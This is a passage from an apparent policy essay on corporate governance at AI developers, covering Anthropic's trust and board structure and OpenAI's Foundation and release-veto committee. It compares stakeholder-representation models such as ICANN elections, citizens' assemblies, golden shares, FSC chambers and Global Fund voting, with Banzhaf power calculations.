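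However, the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said this could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The one-year terms do little to reduce that risk, because only other trustees can decline to re-elect a trustee.

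In late October 2026, the trust had four trustees and an empty fifth seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the US Federal Reserve. The physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined that month (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust still looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The four trustees' careers support that description, although people without a technical background may be able to choose directors who have one.

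*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the filing that trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice, but they cannot set a price, approve a training run or order changes to a model's safety rules.

Four days before the filing, a *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. The charter in force at the time entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. loops interprets this as a way to let the trust intervene through the directors it had elected. Advance notice is a useful warning, but if the trust has to act through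 directors, it depends on their agreement.

The trust's control of Anthropic's board also depends on filling its seats. Jay Kreps left the board in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by late October. Its other three choices were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The remaining directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi of the venture fund Spark Capital. The trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, but while the seat stayed empty its choices made up only half of the six directors. If the six had split evenly, Dario Amodei would normally have decided, because the charter before the listing let the chief executive break ties.

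### When Anthropic's employees vote

One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director, whose seat is subject to an extra check. According to 凤凰网's summary, when the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can accept or refuse the decision. Employees vote on the decision only if the committee refuses it.

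This is narrower than early reports suggested. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The Class E shares let employees settle only a deadlock between the trust and a committee of the board. Employees cannot start the process or nominate a candidate. They also do not vote on the trust's other three directors, the three whom the founders' votes elect, or whether to release a model.

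The committee therefore decides whether employees vote at all, and Daniela Amodei is a member. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board, according to the Reuters report. The trust's power over the board thus makes it easier for a founder to help challenge the trust's choice.

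The one disputed seat out of seven can decide who has a majority. The trust and the founders can each fill three seats without anyone else's agreement, and the designated director holds the seventh vote. Mowshowitz therefore concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Suppose the executives want to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. The trustees cannot forbid it, so they urge the board to. The three directors whom the founders elected support the release, and the designated director joins them. The trust can replace any of its other three directors, but it would still lose four votes to three, so it must replace the designated director. If the nominating committee refuses, the employees' vote determines who controls the board, and probably whether the release goes ahead.

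The outcome would depend on what employees want. Some may know more about the model's dangers than any trustee, and they could preserve the trust's majority by voting for its choice. But many own ordinary shares whose price might fall if Anthropic withheld the model. Anthropic's formal vote makes the kind of staff pressure that OpenAI's board faced in 2023 more orderly, but it doesn't make employees more likely to side with the public.

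A simpler route would be for the board's safety and risk committee to stop the release. Its members in October were Liddell and Narasimhan, both chosen by the trust. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board final authority over such a decision. Under Delaware law, the board can overrule the executives on any business matter, but this general power does not establish when the executives must seek its approval.

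### OpenAI's Foundation and the people on both boards

OpenAI has one controlling body, compared with Anthropic's two. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, can appoint and remove every director of the public benefit corporation that has run OpenAI's business since October 2025. Stokel-Walker put the Foundation's shareholding at 26 percent in November 2026. Investors, including Microsoft, and employees own the other 74 percent, which gives them most of the economic rights but not the power to choose the board.

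Whoever controls the Foundation therefore controls the company. The Foundation's directors fill vacancies on their own board, so they too are guardians. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation has a large financial interest in the business it oversees. A profitable product increases the value of its 26 percent stake and the money available for its charitable work.

The more serious problem is that many of the same people sit on both boards. Suppose a foundation has nine directors, seven of whom also sit on the company's board. Removing a company director takes five votes. Even if both outsiders are in favour, at least three votes must come from members of the company's board, who would be judging decisions they had helped to make.

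Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law who spoke to Stokel-Walker, fears that directors with both jobs will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the arrangement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

Two people sit only on the Foundation's board, which gives it some separation from the company's board. They are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. An observer can tell the Foundation what the company's directors know, which makes the Foundation's power to remove those directors more useful. But Kolter and Christiano cannot use that power without support from other directors.

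### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules are clearer than Anthropic's about who may release a model. A group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, first assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision, require changes to safety measures, and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

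That last provision matters because a company writes its thresholds before it knows everything a model can do. If testers discovered a dangerous ability for which OpenAI had set no limit, the model would pass every formal test, but the committee could still stop it.

However, the committee only has a veto, so a model can be released if the committee does nothing. Its members need to hear about the danger in time, and much of what they know comes from the people whose decision they may have to overturn. Members who also sit on the company's board would face the conflict that Aprill describes. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the committee works because, as Aprill points out, the law requires OpenAI to publish very little about its governance.

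### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

California and Delaware oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, and in October 2025 their attorneys general agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. The memorandum of understanding with California confirms the Foundation's power over the company's directors and the committee's power to halt releases, so these powers are more than internal policy.

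Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced similar terms. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. At least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, must not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to meet this condition, and Kolter and Christiano are enough to satisfy it. OpenAI must also give Jennings's office advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

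The rule on safety goes further than the balancing duty in public benefit corporation law. It gives directors a single aim for one type of decision, which answers part of Jensen's objection. Its weak point is the boundary between safety decisions and commercial ones. Directors who want to release a model quickly could treat the timing as a commercial question, which would let them consider revenue again.

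The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to these promises, but users and employees cannot. These officials have many other duties, and they can also agree to relax the terms. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) in June would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to relax the terms if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

Anthropic relies more on its shareholders for enforcement. While it was private, shareholders needed to own 2 percent of its stock, worth about $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, to sue over the directors' balancing duty. The listing lowered the threshold to $2 million of stock, or about 22,500 shares at the closing price on 20 November, so many more people can now sue. But a shareholder could also sue on the grounds that Anthropic had given safety too much weight.

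The trust agreement should identify who can sue Anthropic's trustees to enforce their duties, but neither that agreement nor a related voting agreement was public in early October. loops called on Anthropic to publish both.

### Which kinds of control these are

Both companies limit investors mainly through guardians, and Anthropic adds founder control.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Guardianship** | The trust elects four of seven directors, one of them subject to challenge | The Foundation appoints and removes every director, and its safety committee can halt releases |
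| **Founder control** | The Class F share decides the general vote and fills three seats | None through special shares, although Altman, a co-founder, makes the first decision on releases |
| **Investor control** | Class A holders decide if the founders deadlock or their share lapses; a vote of 85 percent can end the trust | No power to choose directors |
| **Stakeholder representation** | Employees settle disputes over one seat | None |

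Anthropic's employees have a binding vote, which gives them more power than advisers, but the vote is a way of settling disputes and does not give them a representative on the board. The trust nominates the designated director, and employees can neither choose that person on their own initiative nor dismiss them for ignoring the staff. Employees would have a representative if they could nominate candidates for the seat and remove whoever holds it.

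The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI act on the public's behalf, but they do not appoint directors or vote on the company's decisions, so their role is closer to regulation than to shared control. The Foundation could let outside groups choose some of the Foundation's directors, which would give those groups some control without changing the company's shares. Currently, no group of users, civil society organisation or government chooses a director at either company.

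## Choosing stakeholder groups and their representatives

A company that wanted to give outside groups seats on its board would first have to choose which groups. Nearly everyone uses AI or is affected by it, and a board has room for perhaps a dozen people.

### Which groups qualify

A group's claim to a board seat depends first on how badly the company's decisions could hurt its members and whether they can avoid the harm. People who supply labour, data or money also have a claim, because they may lose what they put in. A group's claim is weaker if a contract, a regulator or a court already protects it. The group's ability to organise also matters, because a seat is of little use to people who cannot choose a director or learn what that director did.

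| Group | Exposure to harm | Contribution | Other protection | Ability to organise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | Errors, lost privacy, dependence on one product | Fees and data | Consumer law; they can often switch | Poor for a billion individuals, good for twenty hospitals |
| **Data workers** | Low pay, distressing material, sudden loss of work | Labels and ratings that models learn from | Employment law, often weak for contractors | Possible through unions, but they are scattered |
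| **Creators** | Models that compete with their work | Text, images and music | Copyright, where it covers training | Good where they have guilds |
| **Neighbours of data centres** | Noise, strain on power and water | Land and local services | Planning law, local officials | Good |
| **Governments** | Security threats, the public cost of accidents | Research money, contracts, infrastructure | Their own power to make law | Already organised |
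| **Future people** | Lasting or irreversible damage | None yet | Only what others do for them | None |

Data workers, who label training examples and rate models' answers, have one of the strongest claims to representation. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) links the AI industry to poor conditions for these workers. Many work for outside contractors, so an election open only to the developer's employees would exclude them.

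Creators also contribute a great deal, but a board seat may be the wrong remedy. Much of their complaint is about money, and Seger and colleagues suggest licensed datasets as one way to pay them. A director chosen by musicians would have good reason to press for royalties but no particular reason to ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The neighbours of a data centre also have a serious grievance, but it concerns one site, so they need a say over its water and power rather than a vote on model releases.

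Governments can protect themselves by legislating, without a board seat. If an AI company does offer a seat to a government, it has to choose which one. Its home government represents only some of the people the company's models affect, and may be one of the company's largest customers.

A company can appoint a guardian to look after the interests of future people, but the guardian would not be their representative, because future people cannot choose one. Living people outside the company, such as victims of voice cloning, pose a similar problem because they do not know in advance that they will be affected. They cannot form an association or register to vote as a group, so in practice the general public has to stand in for them.

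A group's ability to organise should affect how it fills its seat more than whether it gets one. Otherwise the best-organised lobbies would get the seats, and the people with the least protection would get none.

### Letting users vote

Elections give representatives the most familiar kind of legitimacy, because the people affected chose them and can vote them out. Elections need a reliable list of voters and enough turnout.

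Facebook's experience shows how hard the second condition is to meet. Its users voted on policies, not directors. In February 2009, after a backlash against new terms of use, Facebook (2009) promised that a vote on its governing documents would bind the company if more than 30 percent of active users took part. Later policy changes could also go to a vote if enough users commented on them. Management kept control of all product decisions.

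About 600,000 people voted that year, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*, when 60 million were needed. Users backed the proposal, and Facebook adopted it despite the low turnout. Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reports that 342,632 people voted on another set of changes in June 2012, and 297,883 of them preferred the existing rules. Facebook adopted the changes. That December, 668,872 people voted and 88 percent opposed the company's proposals, which included ending the votes, according to DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012). Turnout was 0.07 percent of a billion users, and Facebook adopted the proposals.

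Facebook's management prevailed in all three votes, whether or not the voters agreed with it. Because of the turnout threshold, not voting had the same effect as voting for the company. Facebook had said in 2009 that it would consider lowering the threshold, but kept it at 30 percent while its membership grew fivefold. By the last vote, opponents needed 300 million people to take part, about 450 times the actual turnout.

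Low turnout doesn't prove that users were indifferent. Schrage (2012) says in *Our Site Governance Vote* that Facebook publicised the last vote by email and in users' news feeds, but anyone who looked at the earlier results could reasonably have concluded that voting was pointless. The 88 percent majority doesn't show what a billion people wanted either, because the voters selected themselves, and a random sample of a thousand users would have been a better guide.

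The comments may have achieved more than the votes. *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reports that by June 2012 Facebook had received more than 150,000 comments and made dozens of substantive changes in response. But the company decided which comments to accept, so users were only advisers.

### Electing directors worldwide

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, let users elect five of its 19 directors in 2000. Membership was free to anyone with an email address and a postal address that ICANN could verify. More than 158,000 people applied, and 76,502 activated their membership with a mailed code. Of those members, 34,035 (44 percent) voted, according to ICANN (2000).

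A nominating committee put 18 people on the ballot. Others could qualify with endorsements from 2 percent of the members in their region or 20 members, whichever was greater, and the endorsers had to come from at least two countries. Voters ranked the candidates. If nobody had a majority of first choices, the last-placed candidate was eliminated and those votes moved to the voters' next choices. This was repeated until someone had a majority.

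Each of five regions elected one director, so that regions with few internet users would still be represented. As a result, 130 voters in Africa chose as many directors as 17,745 in Asia and the Pacific. Sixty-six votes were enough to win the African seat. A company or campaign group that planned ahead could easily have enrolled that many supporters.

Voters' identities were also difficult to check, and ICANN's registration system depended heavily on members' good faith. The system had been built for fewer than 10,000 members and could not handle the demand, so an unknown number of people failed to register. The Carter Center, an American nonprofit that monitors elections, sent an observer who had also helped design the election. Its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* calls the vote largely open, competitive and transparent, but finds the integrity of the voter list virtually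 impossible to assess.

In March 2002 ICANN's board turned away from global elections, citing an "easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters". The resolution passed by 14 votes to one, with two abstentions, according to ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 14 March 2002* (2002). The board was describing a risk of capture, not an actual case. Three of the five user-elected directors voted for the resolution. Karl Auerbach, elected in North America, voted against it and complained that he and the other elected directors would lose their seats. An amendment to guarantee some method of choosing their successors failed by 12 votes to five.

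ICANN's election had much higher turnout than Facebook's votes, partly because its voters had chosen to join. Asking people to join works only for those who already care about the organisation. An AI company with a billion users could probably recruit 100,000 keen members, but it would have to check whether rivals, investors or its own staff had recruited them first. Elections are safer where someone already keeps a reliable list of members, as a hospital network does of its hospitals.

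### Nomination by organisations

A company can instead ask organisations to choose directors for their members. A union could choose a director to represent data workers, and a patients' association could do the same for people whose records a medical model processes. Such organisations know their members and have the resources to follow technical business between meetings.

ICANN kept this method when it gave up elections. Its reform plan, *A Blueprint for Reform* (2002), proposed a board of 15 voting directors, six of them chosen by three "supporting organisations" that deal with different kinds of internet names and addresses. Businesses, internet providers and noncommercial users had their own constituencies within the organisation for generic names, such as those ending in .com. A new constituency had to show that it would improve policymaking and that it represented a "meaningful, distinct,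 and interested segment" of the community.

An AI company could sensibly borrow those tests, but ICANN left its board to apply them, and directors who decide which groups qualify can keep out their critics. A company can also manipulate nominations by funding a friendly charity, and an organisation's leaders may pursue aims its members don't share.

Nominators may also ignore the board's overall balance. Before the 2000 election, ICANN's supporting organisations had filled nine seats without providing for geographic diversity, so that diversity had to come from the users' five seats. A nominee's legitimacy extends only to the nominating organisation's members, so this method suits creators and data workers better than the general public.

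### Appointment by a trusted body

ICANN chose to have a nominating committee appoint eight of its 15 directors. The committee was supposed to reflect public, private, institutional and individual interests. The board adopted the plan in June 2002, according to ICANN's *First Interim Implementation Report* (2002), and ICANN began setting up an advisory committee for ordinary users, who had briefly elected directors but were now returning to an advisory role. ICANN's *NomCom 2003 Final Report* explains that the nominating committee helped fill the interim advisory committee, so users did not have a free choice of its members.

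Appointment makes it easier to find people with rare skills and to balance the board. It is also the only workable way to represent future people. But whoever chooses the appointers has a great deal of influence, as Anthropic's founders did when they helped select the first trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

First appointments can also determine whether a body survives. Staff protested against two members of Google's AI ethics council, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) recommends that a separate formation committee with enough time and expertise make the first appointments.

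That committee needs the public's trust, and a technology company may not be able to supply it. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 57 percent of 734 surveyed residents of French-speaking Switzerland trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, while 42 percent trusted Swiss authorities and 10 percent trusted technology companies. The question was not about appointing directors, but these respondents would probably find a panel of university heads more credible than one the company had picked.

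### Selection by lot

The survey was the first step in recruiting a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen at random to study a subject and make recommendations. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 of these volunteers by lot, weighting each person's chances so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

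The participants met over two weekends in November 2025. They spent the first day learning about AI, then chose priorities and drafted 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. They addressed the proposals to politicians and society at large, but nobody was required to act on them.

Snohomish County, in the American state of Washington, held a civic assembly in spring 2026 on how it should use AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Organisers mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand through social services to reach people without a permanent address. The 29 residents they selected spent about 40 hours on the task. Among other things, they recommended that AI should never decide alone on anyone's rights or benefits. The county council had agreed beforehand to respond, but it kept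 the final decision.

These assemblies show that people without technical training can produce specific proposals after a few days' work, but not how such a group would use binding power over a company or cope with executives who wanted a quick answer.

A lottery is hard to rig, and candidates cannot buy votes because there is no campaign. It is easier to influence an assembly through the question it is asked, the briefing material and the choice of experts. Snohomish County's speakers included university researchers, but also the head of a company called Civic Marketplace and a city councillor who works for Dell Technologies. An AI company that ran its own assembly would have more opportunity to steer it.

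Volunteering also distorts the sample. In Switzerland, 44 percent of survey respondents had a university-level education, compared with 49 percent of those willing to attend. The weighted draw brought the share down to 37.5 percent. The draw could correct only for traits the organisers had measured, and nobody knows how the 6,266 people who never replied differed from those who did.

People selected by lot can claim to resemble the public, which gives them a different kind of legitimacy from being elected. Nobody chose them for their opinions, and the public cannot dismiss them, so on a board they would be closer to guardians than to representatives.

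Some proposals would make assemblies permanent or global. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a recommendation for a permanent British assembly, which could check whether anyone had followed its earlier advice. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, call for a global assembly independent of both companies and governments. They argue that evaluators cannot reassure rival companies or states if the AI laboratories bring them in and set the risk limits they use.

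### A golden share for the public

Seger and colleagues propose a way for a committee of public or stakeholder representatives to control a company. The company would issue a *golden share*, which in their version has only nominal value but can outvote all the other shares combined. A purpose trust would hold the share permanently, and the committee would govern the trust. Its members would be either a representative sample of the public, selected by lot, or people elected by stakeholders.

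In a Delaware company, the committee could use this share to choose the whole board and refuse changes to the charter. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests a milder version, in which an outside organisation holds a golden share that it can use only to stop specific violations of the company's mission. Investors would probably accept this version more readily because it wouldn't interfere with ordinary business.

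A small committee drawn by lot could easily miss important groups. A minority that makes up 5 percent of the public has a 63 percent chance of having nobody on a committee of nine. On a panel of 40, the chance falls to 13 percent. A committee of nine may also lack the experience to judge candidates for the board of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Seger and colleagues also suggest a way to deal with the second problem. Public officials, such as state governors, would nominate qualified people for an oversight board, and a group selected by lot would choose among them. Anyone who wanted to control the result would then have to influence both the officials and the group. The group should be able to reject the whole list, because officials could otherwise nominate only friends of the industry.

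They add that two or three members could promise to vote as a public poll or citizens' assembly decided. If those members were company directors, the promise would conflict with their duty to use their own judgement. Giving the assembly its own veto in the charter would be safer.

Seger and colleagues only sketch these ideas, and they don't specify the committee's size, its members' terms or who counts as a stakeholder. Still, a company with a mission trust could try the approach without issuing new shares. For example, Anthropic's trustees currently elect their own successors, but the trust's rules could let a public panel choose them instead.

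### Pay, training, terms and conflicts of interest

Existing AI ethics boards give some idea of how much representatives might need to be paid, although most only advise. Axon, which makes Taser weapons, paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 for a year with two official meetings, according to Schuett and colleagues. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts, reportedly receive six-figure salaries for part-time work.

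Someone with a vote on releasing powerful models should be paid more like the second group. Low pay would limit the job to people with private wealth or an employer willing to support them, and the employer might expect something in return. The pay should be in cash, not stock, and come from a fund the company cannot cut after a vote it dislikes. Meta, for example, funds its Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust.

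Representatives also need training from someone other than the company. The Swiss assembly spent a quarter of its time learning the basics, and a director would need far more time. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold information or hide it in long documents, so representatives should have a budget for their own experts and a right to hear about major decisions in advance. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board.

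ICANN's 2002 plan let directors serve up to three consecutive three-year terms, and members of Meta's Oversight Board can also serve for up to nine years. That is long enough to master the subject, but also to become close to the executives. Limiting people selected by lot to a single term of two or three years would remove any need to please whoever decides on reappointment. It would also make recruitment harder, since only a quarter of the Swiss respondents would give up even four days.

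Schuett and colleagues advise against letting anyone remove a board member over a substantive decision. The company and the rest of the board should follow this rule and be able to remove a representative only for misconduct. But the representative's own constituency should also be able to remove them for voting against its wishes. Requiring a substantial number of signatures for a recall vote would allow this without making every unpopular decision a threat to the representative's job.

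Members should abstain from votes in which they have a conflict of interest, but that works only for occasional conflicts. If a director owns the company's stock, or leads a charity that depends on its donations, the conflict affects almost every important vote. The rules should exclude such people from the start, require nominating organisations to disclose their funding, and make representatives wait a year or two after leaving before working for the company.

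## Dividing seats, votes and vetoes

After choosing its stakeholder groups, a company has to decide how many directors each group gets and how many votes a decision needs. A group's power depends on how often the other groups need its votes, so its share of the seats is a poor guide to its power.

### Power on a twelve-seat board

A board might have four directors from investors, three from workers, three from civil society and two from governments. If a motion needs seven votes and each group votes as a bloc, investors can pass it with either workers or civil society. Without investors, the other three groups all have to agree.

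The *Banzhaf index*, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a group's vote changes the result. Analysts calculate it by listing every combination of groups whose yes votes would pass a motion and counting how often each group is critical, meaning that the motion would fail if that group alone switched to no.

| Groups voting yes | Votes | Critical groups |
|---|---|---|
| Investors, workers | 7 | Investors, workers |
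| Investors, civil society | 7 | Investors, civil society |
| Workers, civil society, governments | 8 | Workers, civil society, governments |
| Investors, workers, governments | 9 | Investors, workers |
| Investors, civil society, governments | 9 | Investors, civil society |
| Investors, workers, civil society | 10 | Investors |
| All four | 12 | None |

Investors are critical five times, workers and civil society three times each, and governments once. A group's share of power, $\beta_i$, is its own count, $\eta_i$, divided by the sum of all the groups' counts, which is 12 here:

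$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}$$

Investors therefore have 5/12 of the power, or 42 percent, with a third of the seats. Workers and civil society have 3/12 each, which matches their share of seats. Governments have a sixth of the seats but only 1/12 of the power, because their votes affect the outcome only when workers and civil society both oppose investors.

Workers who own a lot of stock might vote with investors. Together, the two groups would have seven votes, enough to decide everything. Civil society and governments would keep their five seats but never affect a result.

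If the threshold is raised to eight, the joint bloc needs the support of either civil society or governments to pass a measure. The bloc then has 60 percent of the power, and the other two have 20 percent each. They can stop the bloc only if both refuse to support it, and they cannot pass anything without it.

The same change has a different effect if workers and investors vote separately. When a decision needs eight votes, any three of the four groups can pass it but no two can, so each group has a quarter of the power, even though investors have twice as many seats as governments. If the threshold rises to nine, investors gain a veto, because the other three groups have only eight votes in total.

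The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, which is rarely true of real boards. If workers and civil society want to delay a release and investors object, the motion has six votes and governments decide the outcome. On a board where that dispute came up every month, a power share of 8 percent would badly understate the governments' influence. The index also doesn't account for splits within a group, or for who writes the agenda, has the best information or could withdraw their money.

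Dividing power equally also does not mean that a board can act. With four independent groups, each has 25 percent of the power whether a motion needs eight votes or all twelve. But of the 16 ways the groups can vote yes or no, five pass a motion that needs eight votes and only one passes a motion that needs twelve.

### The Forest Stewardship Council's three chambers

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a nonprofit association registered in Mexico, sets standards for responsible forestry and licenses a label for wood and paper products. Its highest authority is a General Assembly of members, which meets at least every three years. Each member belongs to the environmental, social or economic chamber, and FSC counts each chamber's votes separately.

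FSC's *Statuts* (2026), the French text of its rules, give each chamber a third of the votes, however many members it has. Within each chamber, members from the richer North and the poorer South each have half the votes. Within each half, individuals can have at most 10 percent of the votes, and organisations get the other 90 percent.

A timber company cannot strengthen its chamber by recruiting a hundred others, because each new member only reduces the weight of existing members' votes. That protects FSC from the kind of mass enrolment that worried ICANN. A company could still try to place allies in another chamber, so the environmental and social chambers admit only individuals and nonprofit organisations. Every applicant also needs the support of two existing members.

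A motion passes if it wins a majority in each chamber and two-thirds of the votes overall. A motion with 55 percent support in every chamber fails because it falls short of two-thirds. One with 95 percent in two chambers and 49 percent in the third also fails, despite having nearly 80 percent of the total vote. Half of one chamber, which is a sixth of the total vote, is enough to block any motion, so the northern or southern half of any chamber can do so if its members vote together.

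Members with more than half the voting power in each chamber must take part in the first ballot. If they don't, FSC holds a second ballot with no minimum turnout, so a chamber cannot permanently block a motion by staying away. Abstentions count towards turnout but not towards the result.

FSC (2025) also moved negotiation earlier. Its rules for that year's Assembly let each chamber choose only one motion for late changes and required proposers to get signatures from ten members of each chamber. The board cannot alter a motion once members approve it.

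As in the example above, FSC's board has twelve seats and needs seven votes to pass a resolution. Each of the three chambers has four directors, and at least two from each must vote yes. Three directors from one chamber can therefore stop a resolution that the other nine support. The chair has no casting vote. Ten directors must be present for a vote, so any three can prevent one by staying away. Unlike the Assembly, the board has no second-ballot rule.

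### What the chambers have agreed on and blocked

For decades FSC refused to certify plantations on land that companies had cleared of natural forest after November 1994. GlobalSustain's *Updates on the Finalization of FSC Policy on Conversion* (2021) describes how a working group trying to change that rule settled most of a new policy but could not agree on how companies should make up for past clearing. FSC asked a consultant to write a paper setting out options.

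In October 2022 the Assembly moved the cut-off date to 2020. Companies that had cleared forest between the old and new dates could now qualify, but according to Fern's *In seismic shift, Forest Stewardship Council changes certification eligibility cut-off date*, they are supposed to restore an equal area and remedy past social harm. In *Drive for restoration and remedy behind NGO cautious support for FSC changes*, Rosoman (2022), who advises the environmental group Greenpeace, called the meeting's decisions the most significant change of direction in 20 years.

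Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* reports that the rule change won large majorities in all three chambers, and that many environmental groups were keener on it than economic members were. The environmental chamber could have blocked the motion alone but chose not to, which suggests that it made a bargain more than that it was defeated. Critics still thought industry had won. The Rainforest Action Network said the change rewarded companies with "sordid legacies", according to Mongabay's *With FSC rule change, deforesters once blocked from certification* (2022), and Earthsight reports that the pulp and paper lobby had wanted it for years.

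Earthsight, a campaign group, also accuses industry of blocking other important changes, which the voting rules allow. Progress has been slow, for example, on a system for tracking volumes of certified wood, which could expose companies that sell more certified wood than they buy. A motion to create one failed in the 2020–21 round, according to FSC's *Motions Outcome*. In 2025 members approved a roadmap towards one.

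FSC says members voted on 36 motions at the 2025 Assembly in Panama. They passed 16, including measures to simplify the rules and to help communities and smallholders sell their products. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples and stronger oversight of the remedy process among the 20 that failed.

Indigenous organisations currently join whichever of the three chambers fits their aims. A fourth chamber with equal weight would have cut each existing chamber's share of the votes from a third to a quarter, so the motion needed approval from people who would lose power. National bodies can use a different structure. Paper Advance's *Reflections on the 2025 Indigenous Lands Symposium* notes that FSC Canada already has an Indigenous chamber.

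The oversight motion concerned people waiting for companies to make up for past harm, including about 5,000 in Sumatra and Kalimantan, according to Preferred by Nature. Opponents of the motion also claimed to be helping these people. Soeprihanto (2025) argued in *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress* that more requirements would hinder a process that already worked. When the motion failed, the existing process continued, so those satisfied with it got their way without needing a majority.

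FSC's public list of results doesn't show how each chamber voted, so outsiders cannot tell whether industry blocked either motion or the motion lacked support in every chamber. An AI company that adopts chambers should publish each chamber's vote. Otherwise, the people a representative is supposed to serve will not know who was responsible for the result.

### The Global Fund's two voting groups

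The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria raises money from governments and private donors to pay for health programmes. Under its bylaws, last amended in May 2022, 20 of its 28 board members can vote, in two groups of ten (Global Fund, 2022). The donor group has eight seats for donors, one for business and one for private foundations. The implementer group has seven seats for developing countries, two for nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) and one for people living with or affected by the diseases.

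The board first tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, any voting member may call a vote, and a motion needs the support of two-thirds of those present in each group. When everyone attends, that means seven of the ten donors and seven of the ten implementers. A motion supported by all ten donors and six implementers would therefore fail, despite having 80 percent of the vote.

DCNGO Delegation's *The Global Fund Board* describes the aim as equality between those who supply most of the money and those who run the programmes. A larger contribution does not give the donor group more votes, but it can help a government join that group. The Global Fund's *Board Decisions* describes a plan to give new public donors a share in a voting seat if they pledge more than a set amount in two consecutive funding rounds. Smaller public donors share a non-voting seat.

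Although the groups have equal power, the members within them may not. The three members for NGOs and affected people need at least one of the seven developing countries to join them to block a motion, because seven of ten votes are enough for the group to approve it. If an AI company put data workers and creators in the same chamber as governments, they could depend on the governments in the same way.

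The bylaws also let the board pass motions without a vote unless enough members object. Four objections from either group normally stop a motion, but a motion *not* to fund something passes unless at least four members of each group object. A refusal therefore stands even if all ten implementers and three donors object to it. This rule makes it easier to withhold money than to spend it, which probably suits donors better than the people hoping for grants.

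These rules are stronger evidence of how to divide formal power than of who prevails. The board votes only after consensus fails, so a tally of votes would miss any concessions members made beforehand. Donors can also threaten to pledge less in the next funding round, and that threat may affect the outcome even though both groups have equal votes.

### Majorities, chambers and limited vetoes

The table compares different voting rules on the same twelve-seat board, assuming that all four groups vote independently. The last column shows how many of the 16 possible combinations of votes would pass a motion.

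| Rule | Investors | Workers | Civil society | Governments | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple majority (7 votes)** | 42% | 25% | 25% | 8% | 7 |
| **Majority, with an investor chair breaking ties** | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 8 |
| **Two-thirds (8 votes)** | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5 |
| **Three-quarters (9 votes)** | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| **Majority of every group** | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
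| **7 votes, with a civil society veto** | 30% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 5 |

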